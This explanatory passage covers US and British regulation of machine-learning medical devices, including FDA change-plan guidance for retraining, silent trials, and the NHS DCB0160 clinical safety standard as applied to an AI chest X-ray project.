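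In the United States and Britain, the texts that deal most directly with local populations are guidance. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. They recommend that study participants and datasets represent the intended patients, and that manufacturers monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

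American law generally requires a new FDA review when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, which could include retraining at individual hospitals. The agency's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan state whether each change will apply to all devices or differ between sites. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent trials usually qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, but that the review board must decide whether the software is legally a medical device, which would bring further requirements.

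In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale and report serious incidents, though the rules are not specific to AI. In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 covers how health organisations manage the risks of software they install. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that first ran its system silently, in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, a professional body. It then used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare the safety case for DCB0160.
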